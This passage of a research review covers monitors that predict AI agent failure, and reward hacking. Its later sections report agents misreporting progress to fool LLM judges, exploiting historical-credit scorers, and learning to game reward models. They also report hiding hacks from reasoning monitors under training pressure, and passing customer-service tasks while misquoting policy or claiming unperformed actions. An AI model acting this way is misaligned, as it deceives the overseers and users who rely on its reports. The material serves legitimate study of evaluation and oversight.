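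Measuring the within-task figure requires collections in which agents attempted the same task repeatedly. Only tasks with both a success and a failure can be included, because a task that an agent always solves has no success-failure pairs to compare. The table gives results for predictors that used only the early part of each run. The predictors used the agent's behaviour for the first three collections and the model's internal activations for the fourth.

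| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models acting as agents | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B | – | 0.51 |

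LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten areas, while the other benchmarks cover programming. Each LiveClawBench task has a subject label and a difficulty label, both available before the agent starts. Predictions from these labels alone had an overall AUROC of 0.826, higher than that of the predictors based on the run itself.

The published monitors did no better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the automaton method and matched its published overall result on SWE-agent, but their version's within-task AUROC was 0.507 after one turn. On SWE-rebench, EarlyEval reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when it could only be judging the task. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end.

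The evidence on activations is more contested. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a monitor that uses them to stop hopeless runs early, and reports that monitors limited to behaviour are consistently weaker. In the October study, activations were almost perfect for identifying which software project the agent was working on but nearly useless for predicting which attempt would fail. For the Laguna model, the test could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so *Doomed from the Start* may have found a real signal in its own setting, but its results need a within-task check.

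### Why early signals are weak, and how they can look stronger

Failure becomes easier to predict as a run goes on, at least for some agents. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs lasting at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so short runs dropping out can't explain the rise. On SWE-rebench there was no rise even by turn 20. Li and colleagues found a similar late improvement in agents' stated confidence, which they attributed to agents switching between lines of search.

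Failures are also harder to foresee in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the rank correlation between a model's ability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak agents fail visibly, by looping or misusing a tool, while strong ones make a single subtle mistake in otherwise sensible work. The models differ in other ways too, so ability may not be the cause. If the pattern holds, a monitor will become less useful each time a developer upgrades the agent.

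Some early results look better than they are because of how researchers choose when to judge a run. If a monitor is given the first 25% of each run, the number of turns reveals the final length (12 turns means 48 in total), and long runs fail more often. The final length isn't available while a run is still in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the rebuilt automaton had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 when they cut every run after a fixed, similar number of turns. Predicting failure from final length alone gave 0.614. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for early predictions on programming runs, also measured at the 25% mark, so information about final length probably accounts for part of that figure.

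### What stopping a run has to beat

Even a weak signal might be worth using if it saved enough tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks an agent solved. The simplest policy attempts the tasks in rotation. Another favours tasks with a high success rate per token, estimating the success rates from a different model's attempts. A third stops any run that the automaton flags after five turns.

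Choosing tasks well greatly increased the number solved. With 2 million tokens, the Qwen agent solved 162 of 500 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it rotated through them and 173 under a policy that knew its true success rates. On 250 tasks, the Laguna agent solved 17 to 49 fewer when flagged runs were stopped than when tasks were chosen well, and stopping was no better than plain rotation. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy made no reliable difference.

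They then simulated monitors of known quality. Stopping runs at turn five improved on good task choice alone only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The real monitors had early AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

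These requirements apply to stopping a run at turn five when there are other tasks to use the saved tokens on. A company with one customer database to migrate can't switch to an easier one. The task-choosing policies also used each task's average cost, which a developer starting on new work wouldn't know. The requirements would differ for a monitor that waits longer, since it would have better evidence but fewer steps left to save.

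### Are the probabilities right at each step?

Stopping rules also need calibrated probabilities, but both kinds of AUROC measure only ranking. Raghu and colleagues had an agent built on Gemma 4 31B state its confidence at every step of 201 customer-service runs, and it nearly always said 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. When they adjusted these numbers to match how often runs succeeded, AUROC changed by only 0.010, but a score that depends on the probabilities themselves improved greatly.

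That score is a proper scoring rule, which, like the reward Hathidara used in training, gives an honest probability the best average result. The logarithmic version gives $\ln v$ if the run succeeds and $\ln(1-v)$ if it fails, where $v$ is the stated chance of success. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q\ln v+(1-q)\ln(1-v).$$

If a run succeeds with probability $q$ and the monitor states a confidence $v$ that it will succeed, the derivative of the expected log score with respect to $v$ is $q/v-(1-q)/(1-v)$, which is zero only when $v=q$. A stated confidence of 0.95 scores −0.05 if the run succeeds and −3.00 if it fails, while 0.5 scores −0.69 either way.

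Researchers have often applied such a rule to a single summary of the run, such as the agent's average confidence. But an agent that says 0.2 and then 0.8 has the same average as one that says 0.8 and then 0.2. The Trajectory Proper Score instead adds up the scores at every step:

$$\text{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\big[Y\ln v_t+(1-Y)\ln(1-v_t)\big].$$

Each step's expected score is highest when the forecast is honest ($v_t=q_t$), so with fixed positive weights the expected total is highest only if the forecast is honest at every step.

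The weights have to be fixed in advance, which is difficult when runs vary in length. By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight and rescale the weights to each run's length, so the first step gets 2/3 in a two-step run and 2/11 in a ten-step run. If a run is equally likely to succeed in two steps or fail in ten, the best report at the first step is 0.79 even though the true chance of success is 0.5, because that step carries more weight in the successful run. They prove the theorem for a fixed length, so comparisons between runs of very different lengths need weights that don't depend on how the run ends.

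On the customer-service runs, the adjustment raised the total by 5.67. The original confidence had scored 5.66 worse than a forecast that always gave the average success rate, and the adjusted confidence scored only 0.008 better than that forecast. So the adjustment fixed the scale of the confidence values, but they still contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

A proper score doesn't separate hard tasks from failing runs either. On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues forecast each run's result from the agent's other attempts at the same task and got an average squared error of 0.103. Adding everything the agent did in the current run left the error at 0.103. To check a monitor well, a developer needs both a proper score and a comparison between runs of the same task.

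Stopping runs that the monitor flags also makes its accuracy harder to check, because nobody finds out whether those runs would have succeeded. Raghu and colleagues extend their score to runs that hit a step limit, but they assume that the limit is unrelated to how the run was going. That assumption fails when a monitor stops runs because they seem to be going badly. The simplest remedy is to let a random sample of flagged runs continue.

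### When a warning makes the agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to respond to an alarm without ending the run. They trained a small critic to predict failure, using runs from two question-answering benchmarks, HotPotQA and GAIA. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a message that the action might lead to failure, up to three times per run.

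The critic's AUROC was 0.936, but intervening did not raise any agent's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. On HotPotQA, even the best version of the intervention cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2 points, and one built on GLM-4.7 at best matched its original rate. On GAIA, every version lowered all three agents' success rates. The critic's test used 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks, so the high AUROC may partly reflect which tasks were hard.

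The harm on HotPotQA came entirely from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the Qwen agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it knew that the answer was Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the critic objected to the search, and the run ended after 18 steps without an answer. For MiniMax, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

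A simple calculation shows when intervention pays. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without it, $r$ the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive when $p\,r+p\,d>d$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell 25.5 points from 64%, so $d$ was at least 0.40, however many failures the critic rescued.

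Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities in a pilot of about 50 tasks. For the Qwen agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household, they found $r=0.12$ and $d=0.56$. The threshold is $0.56/0.68=0.82$. The agent failed 89.3% of the time, so intervention should help, and the formula gives

$$0.893\times0.12-0.107\times0.56=0.047,$$

a gain of 4.7 points. This matches the gain measured in the pilot, as it must, because $r$ and $d$ came from the same runs.

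The full test of 202 tasks was a genuine test of the pilot's prediction. The warning message raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, and undoing the last action raised it to 7.9%. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size, since its values of $r$ and $d$ imply a gain of about 8 points at the new failure rate. At a 10.7% success rate, the pilot's 50 tasks produced only about five successes per pass, so its estimate of $d$ was bound to be rough.

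A better critic would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail could have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Letting each agent try twice and always picking the better run would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, though that requires a perfect way of choosing between finished runs. The Qwen agent's success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random equally often.

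### Waiting, and restarting with the old work

Some researchers do report gains. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) present FailFast, a monitor that reads the description of a software fault and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps of runs that last up to 100. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues say that delay and FailFast's training data are likely reasons why it works when very early monitors don't.

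Two parts of the monitor's training address the problem of task difficulty. Wang and colleagues replayed each run's commands and tested the unfinished repair at intermediate steps, so the monitor also learned to estimate how many of the failing tests the agent had already fixed. They also trained it to rank a successful run above a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, which it can't do by recognizing the task.

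With a threshold set to stop about 5% of successful runs, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens for four agents, although it had learned from only one of them. For that agent, Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4%. So more than half of the saving comes from failing runs lasting longer. The agent normally solves 66.6% of tasks, and losing 5% of its successes would lower that by about 3 percentage points.

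When a run ends for good, $r$ is zero, so the success rate can only fall and the benefit has to be financial. A restart changes both quantities. Let $c$ be the share of failing runs that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of successful runs that it interrupts. If a restart succeeds with probability $a$ after a failing run and $b$ after a successful one, then

$$r=c\,a,\qquad d=f\,(1-b).$$

The monitor's accuracy determines $c$ and $f$, and the response to the alarm determines $a$ and $b$. Interrupting a run that would have succeeded does little harm if the agent will probably still succeed afterward.

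RestartSmart, the second half of the system, restarts the same agent without its earlier reasoning but offers it the old code changes as a patch that it can inspect, apply or ignore. For these restarts, the team set FailFast to interrupt about 25% of successful runs, which would have lowered the success rate by nearly 17 points if the runs had not been restarted. Restarting from scratch brought the success rate to 66.8%, almost exactly the same as without the monitor. Offering the old changes raised it to 71.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from saving useful work. When FailFast was set to interrupt only 10% of successful runs, three agents gained 3 to 4 points each but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens in total.

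Delaying interruptions is not enough to make them useful. Vasudev and colleagues found that allowing them only after step five left the Qwen agent 4 points below its normal success rate on HotPotQA and eliminated the gain from interrupting in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues tested a method that gives the agent advice during the run, which helped a weak agent but made a strong one worse. Restarting the run avoids disrupting the agent with a correction partway through.

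The monitor's cost can also determine whether stopping runs early saves money. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge an agent's three most recent steps, starting at step five. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC across different tasks was 0.64 at the first check. The threshold was strict enough to keep 99% of successful runs, so the monitor stopped only 5% of failing ones. But all its checks together cost $0.44, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On the same tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, Claude Opus 5 was a much better judge, with an AUROC of 0.747 on the study's main measure, and stopped 32% of failing runs. Its checks cost $127, which raised the cost per solved task by 34.7%.

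On part of the harder SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss cut the Luna agent's cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. Total spending therefore fell by about 45%, and the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. That is a good trade for a lab running thousands of interchangeable tasks, but a company that needs a particular bug fixed would do better to let the run continue or to restart it with the earlier work available.

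## Can agents earn credit for progress they have not made?

The monitors described so far scored agents that gained nothing from a good score. An agent can benefit from a high score when companies use scores to choose which agent to buy, or when developers use them to choose which actions to reinforce in training. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. A judge may believe an agent's mistaken account of its own work, a scoring rule may credit work that the agent later undid, and training may reinforce whatever habits a flawed scorer rewards.

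### When the agent's account contradicts the screen

*Gaming the Judge*, from January 2026, measures how far an agent's written reasoning alone can change an LLM judge's verdict. In one example, a user wanted a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because the date was wrong. The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with a claim that it had selected 30 March and that the website had confirmed it. The same judge passed the run, although the click and the screenshots were unchanged.

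A pilot test ran two agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, on 50 web tasks. The researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GLM-4.1V, acting as a judge, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points. GPT-4o, also a judge, overestimated it by 22.9 points.

Telling an agent how to write can also change what it does, so the main experiment used edited versions of finished runs. The 800 runs covered 659 web tasks and included 300 runs from AgentRewardBench, the collection by Lù and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning one step at a time, given only that step and the earlier ones. Some rewrites changed only the tone, making the agent sound more expert or more careful. Others added false content, such as made-up progress, made-up website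 faults, or a subtly different version of the task.

Nine models judged the original and rewritten runs. Rewrites that invented progress were the most effective, raising the false-positive rate (the share of failed runs that the judge passed) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. For GPT-4o, the published increases imply a rise from about 29% to 56%. Stronger judges were less affected. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 7.8 points, to one and a half times its original level, when the reasoning blamed the website. The rate for o4-mini rose by 7.5 points, more than double its original level. A confident tone with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 points, while a careful tone had relatively little effect.

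A standard accuracy test would not have shown which judges were vulnerable. Most of the nine had similar F1 scores on the original runs, but invented progress raised their false-positive rates by very different amounts. Poor reading of images doesn't explain the problem, because invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points when it received text descriptions instead of screenshots.

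The simplest defence is to warn the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning. The table shows how many points invented progress added to the false-positive rate with and without this warning.

| Judge | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral, 12 billion parameters | 36 | 32 |

Having the judge write a rubric of key requirements before assessing the run also helped some models, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts from the same judge helped a little. Invented progress increased GPT-4o's false positives by nearly 93% with 4 votes and about 84% with 32. Voting removes random errors, but a false claim that misleads a judge will probably mislead it in most of its verdicts.

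With the reasoning removed or a strong warning added, the share of correct verdicts that the rewrites overturned fell by up to 30% to 40%, but recall (the share of successful runs that the judge passed) also fell by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these defences mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real from invented progress. Honest reasoning helps a judge because it explains what a click was for, and removing it from unedited runs lowered o4-mini's recall by 13 points.

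The experiment shows how easily judges can be misled, but it doesn't show how often agents would mislead them without being told to. Its judges are at least a year old, and it covers only finished runs. I expect a mid-task judge to be easier to mislead, because the page that contradicts a false claim may not have appeared yet. For example, if an agent says it has applied a price filter, the judge may not be able to check the claim until the results load.

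A judge that can inspect the environment doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its progress. But Brown and colleagues found, using false expert reviews, that even a judge that has checked the facts can defer to someone else's conclusion.

### Credit for work that the agent undid

A program that checks the environment ignores the agent's explanations, but it can still give undeserved credit if it counts the wrong moments. Suppose a migration has four equally weighted conditions. The agent meets three of them, then restores an old backup that undoes one. If $c_t$ is the completed share after step $t$, there are two obvious ways to score the run at step $T$:

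$$\text{historical credit}=\max_{t\le T} c_t,\qquad \text{current-state credit}=c_T.$$

Historical credit is 0.75, the best state that the agent ever reached. Current-state credit is 0.5, which is what the company actually has.

Historical credit is easy to implement, since a program only has to record each milestone when it first detects it. To measure how much an agent could gain from it, a tester needs two runs with equal real progress. Otherwise, the run with the higher score may have accomplished more. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) accepts a pair of runs only if the same conditions hold at the end of both and the agent was responsible for the same ones, so any difference in score must come from the scorer.

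The tasks take place in a small simulated environment where an agent creates, changes, deletes and restores records, and each task has three to five conditions. For each of 18 test tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro had three attempts to produce a run that would score higher than an honest, partly finished run without making any more real progress. It produced a valid matching run for 15 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 1, historical credit gave these runs an average of 0.252 more than their honest counterparts (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351). The difference was more than 0.10 in 10 of the 15 pairs.

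Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite case by reversing some of the finished work in 14 honest runs and checking whether each scorer lowered its score. The table includes two LLM judges. One was DeepSeek, given a description of the task's goals, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a checklist it had written from the task instructions alone.

| Scorer | Average undeserved credit | Reversals detected | Average error on honest runs |
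|---|---|---|---|
| Historical credit | 0.252 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek judge | 0.022 | 10 of 14 | 0.036 |
| Gemini judge | 0.017 | 12 of 14 | 0.041 |
| Current-state credit | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Final outcome only | 0 | – | 0.540 |

Some of these results follow from the definitions. Historical credit is a maximum, which can't fall, so it had to miss all 14 reversals. Current-state credit had to give equal scores to runs that ended with the same conditions met, and a lower score when a condition was lost. It took the experiment to show that ordinary, permitted actions could exploit historical credit in most of the tasks, and by how much.

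The last column may be the most useful for a developer. Historical credit made no errors on honest runs, so a developer who tested it only on those runs would have no reason to doubt it.

The table also makes the judges look somewhat safer than they are, because DeepSeek designed those runs to exploit historical credit. When it targeted each judge directly, the average undeserved credit rose to 0.069 for the DeepSeek judge and 0.048 for the Gemini judge. The DeepSeek judge gave more than 0.10 of undeserved credit in 4 of 14 pairs, and the Gemini judge in 3 of 15.

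The 18 tasks were small, with no websites, other users or random failures, and the attacker had instructions to inflate the score. The scorer that credited only conditions that currently held also had the exact list of conditions that defined progress. A company writing its own checklist for a new job couldn't be sure it had listed the right conditions, but it could still avoid crediting one that no longer holds.

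Basing credit on the current state isn't right for every milestone, either. If the agent has to warn the staff before it switches off the old system, the milestone depends on whether the warning went out, which no later action can change. A temporary backup may be essential during the import and useless afterwards, so the agent shouldn't lose credit for deleting it at the end. Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks define which conditions have to persist. For the other conditions, the proper evidence is a record that the event occurred at the right time.

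### A bicycle that went in circles

Historical credit can reward lost progress only once, because reaching the same peak again doesn't raise the maximum. If an agent is instead rewarded for each step forward, it can earn credit repeatedly by losing and regaining the same progress.

In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

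*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To help the agent learn, a designer adds 3 points for every other move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back loses 2 points but earns the 3-point bonus, so the agent gains a point each time. If the task has no time limit, the agent does best by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

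The remedy is to subtract the same amount for a move backwards. The four positions get the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal gets 0. These values are called a potential, and the bonus for each move is the potential after it minus the potential before it. A step forward from one position to the next still earns 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a loop earns no bonus. The table shows the total reward for going straight to the goal and for first looping 20 times between the first two positions.

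| Route | Real task only | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| 20 loops, then to the goal | 57 | 126 | 57 |

The naive bonus makes the longer route score 20 points higher than the direct route. With the potential, the direct route scores 40 points higher, the same margin as in the real task.

### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

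Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any task and any potential. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the potential of state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on later rewards. The bonus for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Discounting these bonuses and adding them up over a run of $T$ steps gives

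$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Let $V_\pi$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the real task, and $V'_\pi$ the average with the bonuses added. Then

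$$V'_\pi(s_0)=V_\pi(s_0)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The subtracted amount depends on where the run starts, not on what the agent does. It is the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best or the differences between policies.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment behaves. Intuitively, other bonuses can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states, and in some tasks that difference will outweigh the real reward.

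The potential doesn't have to be accurate to keep a false claim from earning credit overall. Suppose the potential is an LLM judge's progress score, with no discount, and a false claim raises the score by 0.3. The agent earns a bonus of 0.3 at that step. If the judge later takes back some of that increase, the agent loses the same amount of the bonus. It loses the rest at the end of the run, when the potential has to return to zero, even if the judge never notices that the claim was false.

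A good potential helps the agent learn faster. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is the highest value that any policy can achieve from each state. If the only real reward is 1 for success, that value is the chance of success under the best policy, and the bonus is the change in that chance. An agent that deletes the only export of the payment histories would then lose reward immediately, so it wouldn't have to work out from a failure 200 steps later which action caused it.

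Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives such bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The bonuses are a head start in this sense, and a bad potential, like a bad initial guess, delays learning until experience corrects it. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

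### Why progress can't replace the outcome

The same algebra shows that a safe progress reward can't replace the real reward. If the real reward is removed, $V_\pi$ is zero for every policy, and each one earns exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. An agent that finishes the migration then gets the same total as an agent that deletes both databases. The progress terms can help an agent find a real reward sooner, but on their own they don't make one final outcome score higher than another.

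A developer who has no way to check outcomes might therefore be tempted to let the potential keep its final value. With no discount, the bonuses then add up to

$$\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Loops still earn nothing, because the intermediate values cancel. But the agent's reward now depends on the scorer's final estimate, so the agent benefits from any overestimate that remains at the end of the run, and the false claim worth 0.3 again increases its reward.

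Rewarding an agent for its final progress can change which plan earns the most, even if that progress is measured accurately. Hu and colleagues, for example, use a training reward of 1 for passing plus 0.25 times the share of the task completed. Suppose one plan has a 15% chance of completing everything and otherwise achieves nothing, while another reliably completes 90% but can never pass. The first earns $0.15\times1.25=0.19$ on average and the second earns $0.25\times0.9=0.23$, so training would favour the plan that never passes. Some users would prefer that plan too, since it gets most of the work done. But completing most of the work is a different goal from passing, and a developer should choose it deliberately.

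RePro, the hindsight training method, carries another risk because the agent writes the estimates that determine its bonus. It could increase the bonus by writing a lower estimate at the start and a higher one at the end. The bonus cap of 0.1 limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive.

Bahrpeyma's review of the theory lists further conditions. Training must still include the real reward, because the guarantee compares policies by how well they do on it. The scorer can change during training only if the changes in score still cancel, which requires using the same value for a state on arrival and on departure. If an engineer retrains a PRM and recalculates only some of the scores in stored runs, the sum no longer depends only on the first and last values.

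The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent will have learned by the time training stops. A scorer that can be fooled may teach an agent bad habits early on, and the real reward may not correct them before training ends. This is more likely if the agent rarely succeeds, because it then rarely receives the real reward.

### Training on the scorer's opinion

Some developers do use a PRM's score as the whole reward, and the theory offers no protection in that case. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (March 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model's only reward was the score from one of two published PRMs. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy.

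The rewards from the process reward models (PRMs) rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The two PRMs failed in different ways, and each failure reflects what that PRM was built to measure.

Skywork's process reward model (PRM) estimates the chance of success. When a model was trained with the PRM's estimate after the last step as its reward, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions that looked like good mathematics but were wrong.

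Qwen's process reward model is designed to detect the first mistake, so the reward was the lowest score of any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well on step correctness because it contained no mistakes. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward and their agents learned to restate the question.

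Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the Skywork reward depended on style. They had another model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems from the 2025 competition, without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average Skywork reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from phrasing that the PRM happened to score highly. The remaining 57% survived the rewording, but the model still solved almost nothing, so this part doesn't show that its reasoning improved. The model may have learned to include the kinds of steps that usually appear in correct solutions.

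A check before training would not have revealed this weakness. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording changed the average scores of Qwen's PRM and a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.01 to 0.02. Style can still matter more during training, because training favors whatever wording raises the PRM's score, and ordinary solutions aren't written to do that.

Other checks did reveal problems. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the PRMs the solution without the question, the average score fell by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. A PRM that gives nearly the same score without the question can't be relying much on whether the solution answers it. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15.

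The researchers also searched directly for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found for the small Skywork PRM raised its average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method raised the larger Skywork PRM's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered Qwen's from 0.287 to 0.245. Qwen's PRM resisted this attack, yet it was the one that gave a perfect score to an empty answer after 100 steps of training, so passing one kind of attack test is poor evidence that a scorer will withstand another.

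The problems in the training experiment were far too hard for such a small model, which solved almost none of them at any point. It had little chance of earning reward by solving them, so the results show that scores can rise without improvement, but not that they usually do. A comparison with a model trained on correct answers would have shown how much improvement was possible.

The evidence also comes entirely from mathematics. An agent that acts in an environment has to produce actions with visible results, so a scorer might recognize an empty promise more easily. But such an agent also has many more ways to look busy without making progress.

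Choudhury's household agents are an exception, because they also trained on PRM scores and their real success rate rose. But their PRM learned from new runs with checked results in every round. If the agent had found actions that scored well but didn't help complete the task, the next round's results would have shown that they didn't help. Tiwari and colleagues kept their PRMs fixed, so nothing corrected the PRMs' mistakes as the model learned to exploit them.

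### Training on what an agent writes

Developers might try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing an agent whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google estimated how training pressure affects a model's written reasoning by analysing a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

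These figures suggest that the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were unmentioned. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, about 46 of them unmentioned. This assumes that the solution features are a fair measure of how many hacks there were, which they may not be.

In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, which might have increased during training anyway.

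A monitor that looked for admissions in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse. The same could happen with a progress judge that reads an agent's reasoning. If the judge's scores are also used as a training reward, the agent may learn to leave out the doubts and failed attempts that the judge needs.

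## How do progress scores differ from scoring only the outcome?

An outcome score is usually harder to game than a progress score, because an agent can rarely pass a final check by sounding confident. But an outcome score reduces a run of hundreds of steps to one number, and two runs with the same score can differ in ways that matter to a user.

Failed runs differ in how far they got. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small agent was trained on ALFWorld's household tasks, 39% to 47% of its runs completed at least one subgoal but scored zero because they failed the task.

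### Successful runs that broke the rules

Successful runs also differ in quality. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, an agent helps airline passengers or online shoppers and passes mainly by leaving the company's database in the right state. An agent can pass even if it misquotes the refund policy, invents a flight detail or skips a required check.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5 judged each run using the company's policy, the correct solution and the full record of the run. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's preferences and answered every question.

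| Agent and setting | Successful | Successful and clean | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral beats Kimi on the shop tasks when only outcomes count, but falls behind when violations count too. Counting violations lowers measured reliability even more. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without violations on only 24%.

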